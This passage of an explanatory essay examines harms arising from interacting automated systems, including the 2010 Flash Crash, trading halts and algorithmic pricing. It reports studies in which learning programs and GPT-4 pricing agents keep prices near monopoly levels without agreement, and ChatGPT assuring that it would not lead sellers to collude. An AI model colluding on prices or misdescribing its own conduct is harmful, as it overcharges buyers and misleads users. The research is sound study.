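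On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed for more than 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* (2026) summarises the company's preliminary report. Microsoft had introduced a defect into its gateway servers in July, but nobody noticed it until heavy traffic coincided with extra traffic redirected from Teams, its meeting service, and the loss of about 14% of server capacity for an unrelated reason. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the ones that still worked. This helps when one server fails, but here it spread the problem until more than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) adds that a separate mechanism for containing such a failure didn't work either.

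Microsoft said that AI agents had played no part. But AI may have contributed indirectly to other outages that week. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that companies are hurrying to fix security flaws that AI has found, and that some of the fixes have caused failures. In principle, this could be a consequence gap. An AI service finds real flaws, engineers repair each one, and nobody tracks how many changes the systems can absorb at once.

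The evidence for this is thin so far. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, listed nine outages from one week. Bank executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly told Congress that fixes for security flaws had caused the outages, but Hochstein found explicit reports of such fixes for only one of the nine, at the NSA itself.

### What the records leave out

Operators decide what to publish. AWS promises a public summary only when a problem has a broad and significant effect on customers, so smaller interaction failures may never be reported publicly. According to Hochstein, Microsoft's own report on the November outage seems to be open only to its customers. Even published reports can be vague. Only four of the 11 reports on failures that Tang and colleagues attributed to interactions mentioned any change to the code involved.

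Failures that stop a service are also much easier to notice than failures that make it slightly wrong. Of the 120 failures in Tang and colleagues' collection of free software, 89 (74%) caused some kind of crash, but the researchers acknowledge that silent failures are less likely to be recorded. If users reported every crash but only one in ten of the other failures, the 31 recorded non-crash failures would represent 310 actual ones, and crashes would make up 22% of the total.

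Harm to outsiders is the least likely to be recorded. Websites turned away real visitors because of Cloudflare's zero scores, but those visitors weren't Cloudflare's customers, and many probably didn't know which company to complain to. The healthcare model that Kroll and colleagues discuss did harm without crashing, by underestimating how ill Black patients were, so an operator that looked only for outages would have recorded nothing.

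## Trading algorithms and sudden market crashes

Financial exchanges record the time and price of every trade and the accounts on both sides, so investigators of a market crash have much fuller evidence than cloud companies publish about their outages. Markets also resemble Drexler's pool of services, because many separately owned programs do narrow jobs for their own clients and affect one another through orders and prices.

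An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. If the best offers to buy are for 10 contracts at $99 and 20 at $98, someone who sells 15 right away gets $99 each for 10 and $98 each for the other 5. A *market maker* offers to buy and sell at the same time, perhaps at $99 and $101, earns the difference, and tries not to hold much for long. Selling a very large amount at once would use up the offers to buy, so an *execution algorithm* splits an investor's order into small pieces and sends them out over minutes or hours according to a rule. A market is *liquid* if it can take a large order without much change in price.

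### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The official account of the 2010 "Flash Crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. The account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and was then worth about $55,000.

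Worries about Greek debt had already made traders nervous. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Officials later confirmed that the company was Waddell & Reed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). The company's execution algorithm was programmed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

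High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, and the price of the E-mini fell about 3%. *Arbitrageurs*, who profit when closely related assets have different prices, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, so share prices fell too.

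Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, explained in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that too few parties were willing to buy contracts and keep them.

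At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its contracts after the lowest point. Compared with the previous day's close, the E-mini was down 4.4% at 2:40, 9.2% at its lowest and 5.1% at 3:00, according to slides for a joint meeting (SEC and CFTC, 2010).

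Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had set their programs to pause if prices moved too far, and many programs did. Staff then had to work out whether their data was wrong and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller offers, and a significant number withdrew completely.

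Investors' orders to sell at any price then reached *stub quotes*, the absurd prices that market makers post only because they must quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Pausing kept each firm from trading on false data, but no firm's program tracked how many others had paused. Amazon's health checker had a similar flaw in 2025, when it removed servers one at a time without tracking how much capacity was left.

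### Sales that increase their own target

The algorithm's rule created a feedback loop, because its own sales added to the volume that set its next target. Let B be everyone else's ordinary trading each minute and Sₜ the algorithm's sales in minute t. Suppose each contract it sells leads to k contracts of trading in total, including the sale itself, as fast traders pass it around. Then

Sₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (B + k × Sₜ).

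With 10,000 contracts of ordinary trading a minute, the algorithm starts by selling 900. Its later sales depend on k:

| Minute | Sales if k = 5 | Sales if k = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 5,280 |

When k is 5, sales level off at about 1,636 a minute. When k is 12, each contract sold adds 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 contracts to the next minute's sales, so sales keep growing until the order runs out. Sales stop leveling off once k reaches 1/0.09, or about 11. The number of investors who actually want the contracts stays the same in both columns.

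These figures are invented, and many other things affect volume in a real market. But the formula does show that the algorithm ignored price, so a fall in price could not slow the selling.

Selling faster when trading volume rises is sensible on an ordinary day, when heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In Leveson's accident model, the algorithm had a poor process model because it treated volume as a measure of demand.

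The same company had used a safer method for an earlier sale of at least this size, combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. In that sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. According to the New York Times summary quoted in *Flash Crash report released*, Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm, but Waddell & Reed set its parameters.

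### Rival explanations of the crash

According to the official account, nearly every program worked as designed. The algorithm followed trading volume, the high-frequency traders reduced their holdings, and the firms' safeguards stopped them from trading. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". The crash is therefore a good example of a consequence gap, although an instruction to sell $4.1 billion of futures without regard to price is arguably a bad specification. As with Mars Polar Lander, the component met its specification, but whoever wrote the specification had missed something about the component's surroundings.

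In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second.

The high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded while the price fell, but the market makers did. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their exposure sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The two groups could have absorbed at most a fifth of that excess.

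This supports the view that the high-frequency traders worked as designed, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of the purchases that used up existing offers to sell, but 58% of those just before the price rose and 15% of those just afterwards. They were apparently taking the last cheap offers before slower traders could. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, concluded that these traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others.

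The study is a limited check on the official account. It covers only completed trades, so it can't show whether a firm withdrew its offers before anyone accepted them. The regulators also drew partly on a preliminary version of the study, so its agreement with their report is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue instead that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally, when somebody sells a lot of E-minis, arbitrageurs buy them and sell related assets elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in other markets. Without arbitrage, a large seller can sell only to buyers in the same market (Menkveld 2017).

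In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. At the widest gap, an E-mini was over 1% cheaper than the equivalent holding in SPY, a fund that follows the same index. He and Menkveld estimate that the crash cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6% of its sale.

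This seems to contradict the official account, in which arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into shares. Both could be true if arbitrage worked during the first minutes and then failed. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" and don't establish why arbitrage failed. If arbitrageurs stopped because prices had become too risky, their programs may have worked as designed. Yueshen also mentions technical problems such as a faulty cable, which would be a component failure.

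The fourth explanation is manipulation. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's complaint, his orders at times made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini's order book on 6 May. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

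Programs that read the order book may have lowered their prices because they treated Sarao's offers as genuine. They would have been working as designed, even though he was deliberately misusing the market. But his guilty plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash. The CFTC alleged that he switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and his orders that day came to about $200 million, compared with the fund company's $4.1 billion. He may have weakened the market beforehand, but it's hard to see him as the main cause.

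None of the four explanations requires a program to have broken its specification, although Menkveld and Yueshen's allows for it. The explanations differ more over which actions mattered, which is difficult to settle from one afternoon because nobody can rerun that afternoon without the large sale or without Sarao.

### Two later crashes and a faulty server

On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within about 12 minutes, with no clear news to explain it. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a report by five US agencies, found no single cause. High-speed trading firms kept the gap between their buying and selling prices narrow but offered to trade smaller amounts, while banks widened the gap. Both are ordinary ways to limit losses in a volatile market, but together they left fewer offers for anyone who still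 needed to trade.

The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar during morning trading in Asia on 7 October 2016, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements found no single cause. Few people trade pounds at that hour, and the staff on duty had less experience with the currency. Some banks also had to protect other positions by selling more pounds as the price fell.

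On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, introduced new software for handling customers' orders. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had copied the software to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still contained a program that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders carried a signal that switched this program on. The program didn't track which customer orders it had already completed, so it kept sending out more orders. In about 45 minutes Knight built up billions of dollars of unwanted shares, and it lost more than $460 million.

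An engineer could have found this fault by sending one of the new orders to the eighth server. The fault also involved an interaction, because Knight had reused an old signal for a new purpose, but Knight controlled both the signal and the server and could have checked them. Knight also bore most of the harm, whereas in the 2010 crash much of the harm fell on ordinary investors whose sell orders arrived after the buyers had gone.

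### Pausing a market without modelling it

The five-second pause in 2010 was triggered by a *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops trading after a large price move. Many investors place *stop orders*, which sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. These sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next group of stop orders. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes how an exchange pauses order matching when such a chain would move the price out of a set range.

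In 2010, the limit for the E-mini was six points, or a little under 0.6% of the index, which stood at about 1,056 when the pause began. During the pause, traders could add, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the price at which trading would resume.

To pause trading, the exchange only had to compare a price with a limit, without knowing about the fund company or predicting what high-frequency traders would do. This resembles the British rule that makes car chargers wait a random time. A pause also gives slower buyers time to arrive.

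The recovery began so soon after the pause that the pause probably helped. But this happened only once, and the price had already fallen far enough to attract buyers, so we can't be sure the pause was needed. The pause also covered only the E-mini, while trading in many shares was still breaking down.

US regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares. The first proposal, as reported by Compliance Week, was to pause trading in certain shares whenever they moved by 10% or more within five minutes. In 2020 the CFTC adopted broader principles directing futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic orders. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), by Ananth Madhavan, linked the extreme price moves of 2010 to trading being split among many exchanges. He expected the reforms to help but didn't think they had ruled out another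 crash with a different trigger.

On 24 August 2015, the trading pauses added to the disruption. US share prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China, and the new rules triggered nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. A market maker prices such a fund by adding up the value of its holdings.

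If a fifth of a fund's holdings are in shares that have stopped trading, and each of these may have lost between 0 and 20% of its value, the value of the whole fund is uncertain by 4%. A market maker that normally earns a few hundredths of a percent on a trade then has good reason to stop quoting. The fund's price falls further than its holdings justify, which may trigger another halt. Trading in some funds halted again during the recovery because their prices rose faster than the halt rule allowed.

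Each halt followed its specification, regardless of the other halts. The Office of Financial Research's *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* cites the 2010 report and the SEC's research on that day as evidence that a shortage of buyers in one market can spread to others. A similar problem occurred when the pound fell in 2016. The Chicago exchange paused trading in its pound futures, and some firms that used those futures to set their own currency prices then withdrew.

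One remedy is to coordinate halts, so that trading in a fund pauses when enough of its holdings have paused. But someone has to decide which markets to halt together, and halting more of them at once leaves investors with fewer places to sell. A single circuit breaker can work without a model of the traders, but a large set of them seems to need at least a rough model of how the markets depend on each other.

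### Algorithms that learn to trade

The programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had chosen, but central banks now also worry about programs that learn their own rules. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then all sell at once. It also suggested that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. These warnings describe what could happen and don't document a crash caused by learning programs.

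Some evidence also counts against the fear that AI traders will all follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, had language models repeat classic experiments on herding, in which each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier participants chose. The models relied on their own hints more than people had, so they copied others less. When told explicitly to maximise profit, however, they followed the crowd in situations where that was the best choice. Two firms that use the same model on the same news may also sell together without copying, or even knowing about, each other.

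Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a less visible danger in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which several programs had information about an asset's value, while other participants traded at random. Each program scored every action it could take in each situation and updated the scores according to the profit it made. Trading heavily on good information earns a profit but also moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for everyone. Without exchanging messages, the programs learned to trade less heavily, and they earned more than they would have by competing.

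One way the trading programs learned to hold back depended on there being little random trading. A program could then tell from an unusual price that somebody had probably traded too heavily. The programs responded by trading aggressively for a while, which made holding back the better choice for all of them. Pricing algorithms in shops can similarly learn not to undercut each other, so consumers pay more.

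When there was more random trading, the programs traded cautiously because of a mistake in how they learned. A large trade sometimes lost money by chance. The program then gave trades of that size a low score and stopped making them, so it never corrected the score. All the programs learned this way, so they all became too cautious.

In both cases, prices reflected less of the programs' information, and the market became less liquid. These were simple programs in an artificial market with stable rules, and Dou, Goldstein and Ji were studying profits and prices rather than crashes. But a large order moves the price further in a less liquid market. A circuit breaker wouldn't trigger while liquidity was falling, since no price would have moved suddenly.

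## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes watching both prices climb until one reached the figure in his title.

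He worked out from the prices that each seller was following a simple rule. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

which is growth of about 26.8%. If bordeebook's copy had started at $40 (an assumed figure), it would have reached $23.7 million in about 56 rounds, or eight weeks.

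Both rules make sense. Profnath apparently wanted its price to be slightly lower than any other. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and hoped its better customer ratings would attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy a copy elsewhere, so it needed a markup. But because profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, any markup above about 0.17% would have made the prices grow without limit.

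In a test against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped. Neither program had an estimate of the book's value or a maximum price. On 19 April, after somebody noticed, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97.

This is a clear consequence gap, but it did almost no harm because nobody would pay millions for a textbook. Pricing programs can do more damage when they settle on a price that buyers will pay.

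### Programs that learn not to undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. They used *Q-learning*, the method by which Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated traders learned to hold back. The program keeps its scores in a table, with a row for every situation and a column for every action, and each cell holds an estimate of long-run profit. After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

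new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

Here α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with present profit. The program starts by choosing actions at random, then gradually shifts to the one with the highest estimate.

In the basic version of the simulated market, two firms sold similar products. Each chose from 15 prices, ranging from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more that period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which uses a four-firm version of the same market, gives these prices as about 1.47 and 1.93 if each product costs 1 to make.

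Each program's only input was the two prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices per program, there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations, so each table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. The programs started with no information about demand and couldn't exchange messages.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is a firm's average profit, πᴺ its profit at the competitive price and πᴹ its profit at the monopoly price. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. Across all the learning settings they tried, with 1,000 sessions for each, Δ came out between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

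High prices alone don't prove much, since the programs might have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period, and both prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. In sessions where prices had settled at 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price to about 1.54. The program that made the first cut was worse off in more than 95% of cases.

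A further test lowered δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits. When δ was 0.35, their extra profit over the competitive level (Δ) fell to 16% of what a monopoly would gain. This fits the idea that the programs kept prices high because they had learned that a price cut would reduce their later profits.

### Slow learning in an artificial market

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down. At five minutes per period, that would be about eight years, and few shops could afford the losses from setting prices partly at random for that long.

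Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open question, but they point out that profits began to rise long before the programs had finished learning, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. To test this, they paired trained programs with new partners. Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again quite rapidly. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the original eight years, though that could still be most of a year.

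The market was also unrealistically simple, with steady demand and identical firms. Random changes in demand lowered Δ to between 70% and 80%, and a large difference in costs lowered it to 71%. Letting a firm enter and leave at random lowered it the most, to below 60%. But the researchers tried these changes one at a time, and a real market would have all of them at once. In a separate article on competition policy, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call the risk real but say its seriousness is still hard to assess.

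Other economists doubt that the programs are colluding. In Lee's summary, den Boer and colleagues, and Abada and Lambin, showed that too little experimentation can produce prices that only look collusive. Asker and colleagues found that the result depends on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. The forced price cuts answer part of this criticism. However, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's in only about half the sessions, though the typical loss from falling short was tiny.

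Buyers pay the same high prices whether a pricing program overlooks profitable price cuts or correctly avoids unprofitable ones. But the cause affects how long those prices would last, because only the first gives the firm a reason to replace its program.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, and pricing software that learns became widely available to them in 2017. No public record shows which stations use it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) infers adoption from the stations' prices.

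Two of the researchers explain the method in an article with the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to the crude oil price and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

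A station that buys new software may also have a better manager or be on a busier road. To allow for this, the researchers used the number of other stations of the same brand that had adopted the software, reasoning that head office doesn't choose software to suit one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted the software than where none had, and adoption by only some made no difference.

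A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues gives more detail on areas with two stations, although its estimates are older. When both stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 1.60 euros on a 50-litre tank. The rise began about a year later, which would fit with the algorithms needing time to learn. The stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

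The difference between one station adopting the software and two adopting it is the most useful finding for studying consequence gaps. A regulator who tested the software at one station, while a competitor's staff set prices by hand, would have found no harm, just as a trial in one house would not reveal the overloaded transformer.

The evidence is limited because the researchers never saw the software and may have misclassified some stations. Many German stations also bought their software from one supplier, a2i Systems (Harrington 2024), so two neighbouring stations thought to use different programs may have been using the same one. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software to find out.

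### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices from its first day, so the objection about slow learning doesn't apply. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

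The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. In the first, they told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but they were much higher under the first, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. A shopkeeper choosing between the two versions would have little reason to expect the first to raise prices so much.

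Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with one such warning. This raised the agent's price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while notes about undercutting lowered it by about as much. But the warnings can't fully explain the high prices, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

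Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no. A cautious merchant could therefore ask first, get an honest-sounding assurance and still end up charging collusive prices.

Real competitors may use models from different companies. Lee's experiment simulated a market of four firms run by the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each allowed. When all four firms used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly with Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT. The GPT firms' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, which hurt both buyers and sellers. Something similar happened faster with the book about flies.

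Mixing models made no significant difference to collusion on average, though the market with four different models was less collusive than the average market with only one. The Gemini firm tended to open with the highest price. Its competitors then charged a few cents less and took more of the profit, so the Gemini firm gained less from the higher price than the Claude and DeepSeek firms did.

Instructions may not be enough to prevent this. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which forbidding collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but external enforcement did. The danger may also extend beyond competing sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which online platforms and their sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

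### Whether the harm is a consequence gap

These cases seem to fit the definition of a consequence gap. The programs' specification is to earn money for their owners, and they meet it. Neither a Q-learning table nor the instructions to GPT-4 include the cost to buyers. At the petrol stations, the harm appeared only when all the local competitors had adopted the software.

In the case of the 400 electric cars, replacing the separate programs with a single planner that kept their aims would protect the transformer without making the drivers worse off. For two competing shops, however, a single planner would set the full monopoly price, which would raise Δ from 85% to 100% and leave buyers worse off.

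Sharing plans can help charging companies avoid a peak, but it can also make it easier for petrol stations to raise prices. Dividing the work between separate programs harms the transformer but gives buyers some protection. On this view, the fault is in an objective that leaves buyers out.

It is also likely that at least one program represents the effect. Each program sets a price, so it holds a number that varies with what buyers lose. A trained Q-learning program also assigns low values to price cuts because its competitor will respond, and GPT-4 sometimes gave the same reason for not cutting prices in plain English. But none of them holds the price that competition would have produced, which they would need to detect overcharging.

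There is still a case for calling this a gap. In Lee's market, if all four firms charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 until the others respond. Firms therefore normally undercut each other until each earns about 0.08, which benefits buyers even though no firm is trying to help them. Competition protects buyers much as the British random-delay rule protects the grid, and pricing programs can remove that protection without anyone deciding to.

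The learned high prices seem to be a partial case of a consequence gap. They arise from a combination of programs, and no test of one program would reveal them. But the usual remedy, giving the components a shared view of the whole, would make the high prices worse. The book about flies and the markets in which GPT's prices drifted too high are full cases, because a planner working only for the sellers would have corrected those prices.

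### When competitors share a pricing service

Competitors that buy prices from the same service already share a view of the whole market. RealPage sells pricing software for apartment buildings. According to Clark and Ershov, renters and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software let owners coordinate on higher rents. A similar lawsuit accused Las Vegas hotel operators of using a program called Rainmaker to coordinate on higher prices.

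Lawyers call such an arrangement *hub-and-spoke* collusion because the competitors, the spokes, coordinate through a hub instead of contacting one another. A service that collects data from all the landlords in a city can model the combined effect of its recommendations on rents. If it then uses those recommendations to raise the landlords' joint income, the harm comes from its objective rather than from a failure to model that effect.

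Competitors can also use the same software without pooling any data. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models firms that predict what each customer will pay, and finds that customers do worse when the firms' algorithms are more closely correlated. For example, suppose two shops each quote a customer either $8 or $12, with equal probability, and she takes the lower price. If the shops' predictions are independent, at least one quotes $8 three quarters of the time, and she pays $9 on average. If both use the same predictions, they always quote the same price, and she pays $10 on average, even though neither shop has raised its average quote.

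The paper also finds that as customers become more sensitive to price, firms have more reason to give up some accuracy for this coordination. Correlated software therefore falls between independent programs and a service like RealPage, since the firms gain from having chosen the same supplier even though nothing has to pass between them.

### What competition law covers

Under competition law, raising prices is generally illegal only if firms agree to do it. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition statute in most countries, even if prices rise. Firms that agree to fix prices through software break existing law. A hub-and-spoke case is harder to prove, because the plaintiffs must show that using the hub amounted to coordinating with competitors.

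Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was talking about companies that don't understand their own pricing technology. His remark doesn't settle whether two companies break the law if they fully understand their programs and never agreed on anything.

One proposal is to judge the pricing rule itself. Calvano and colleagues point out that a court can demand a pricing program and test it in a simulation of the industry, which it can't do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could run such tests before firms use the software and flag programs that respond to every price cut in order to keep prices high.

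Inspecting a language model's code won't help much, because the pricing rule isn't written there. Running the model in a simulated market could still work, but Lee's results suggest that regulators would have to test models in combination. Lee tested 11 of the 35 different markets that four firms can form by choosing among four models, and the number of possible markets rises to 715 with ten models.

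Even a reliable test for collusion would miss some of the harm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that two sellers can reach near-monopoly prices with strategies that are best replies to each other and contain no threat to respond to a price cut. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows in a model that all firms' prices can rise if just one firm adopts faster pricing technology. That conflicts with the finding from German petrol stations, where one adopter made no difference, but that market may be unusual because everyone can see everyone else's prices.

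*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that competition law can't solve a problem that doesn't depend on collusion. It proposes regulating when and how firms set prices. One such rule is a limit on how often prices may change. Suppose a petrol station gains 100 euros a day by undercutting its neighbour. If the neighbour's program matches the cut within five minutes, the station gains only about 35 cents, so it has almost no reason to cut its price. If the neighbour has to wait until the next day, the station gains the full 100 euros.

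Like a circuit breaker on an exchange, such a rule needs no model of the programs it restrains. But it would also delay price cuts when oil becomes cheaper.

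## Experiments on systems composed of AI components

An experimenter can replace one part of a system built from AI components, or connect the same parts differently, and run the task again, which is impossible for a past case like the software used by German petrol stations in 2017.

An experiment on a system of AI components can measure three outcomes, all often called "failure". The task may fail, as when a charging system leaves a car empty. An error may spread, as when one service gets a driver's departure time wrong and every later service plans around it. Or the task may succeed but harm people outside the system, as when all 400 cars are charged by morning but the transformer is ruined. Only measuring the third outcome tests directly for a consequence gap, and few experiments do so.

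### Repairs that did not improve the captions

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment on a program that wrote captions for photographs. The program had three parts. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, choosing from 1,000 common ones. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned the words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker then compared the sentences with the picture and picked one.

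To find out which part to improve, the researchers paid people online to correct each part's output, which let them test a repair before anyone had built it. For example, workers corrected the detector's word lists for 1,000 images, the researchers fed the corrected lists back into the program, and workers rated the new captions.

| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
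| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, all repairs | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, and repairing everything in the detector improved them less than correcting the objects alone. These differences are only 7 and 11 captions in 1,000, so they may be due to chance, but individual captions show how a repair can make the result worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse because the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a sentence about a person instead. A correct list of activities could also lead to a caption like "A woman holding an office".

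The language model wrote likely sentences from a list of words, as it was designed to do. Developers may also have tuned a later component to compensate for an earlier component's usual mistakes, in which case correcting those mistakes disrupts the later component.

The program's designers had expected the detector to be the best part to improve, but repairs to the reranker helped more. Even a perfect reranker could not fix every caption, since only about 81% of the images had a satisfactory one among the ten best candidates. The parts interacted less than the odd cases suggest. Repairing the three parts separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, while repairing them together gained 29.1.

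### Why groups of agents fail at tasks

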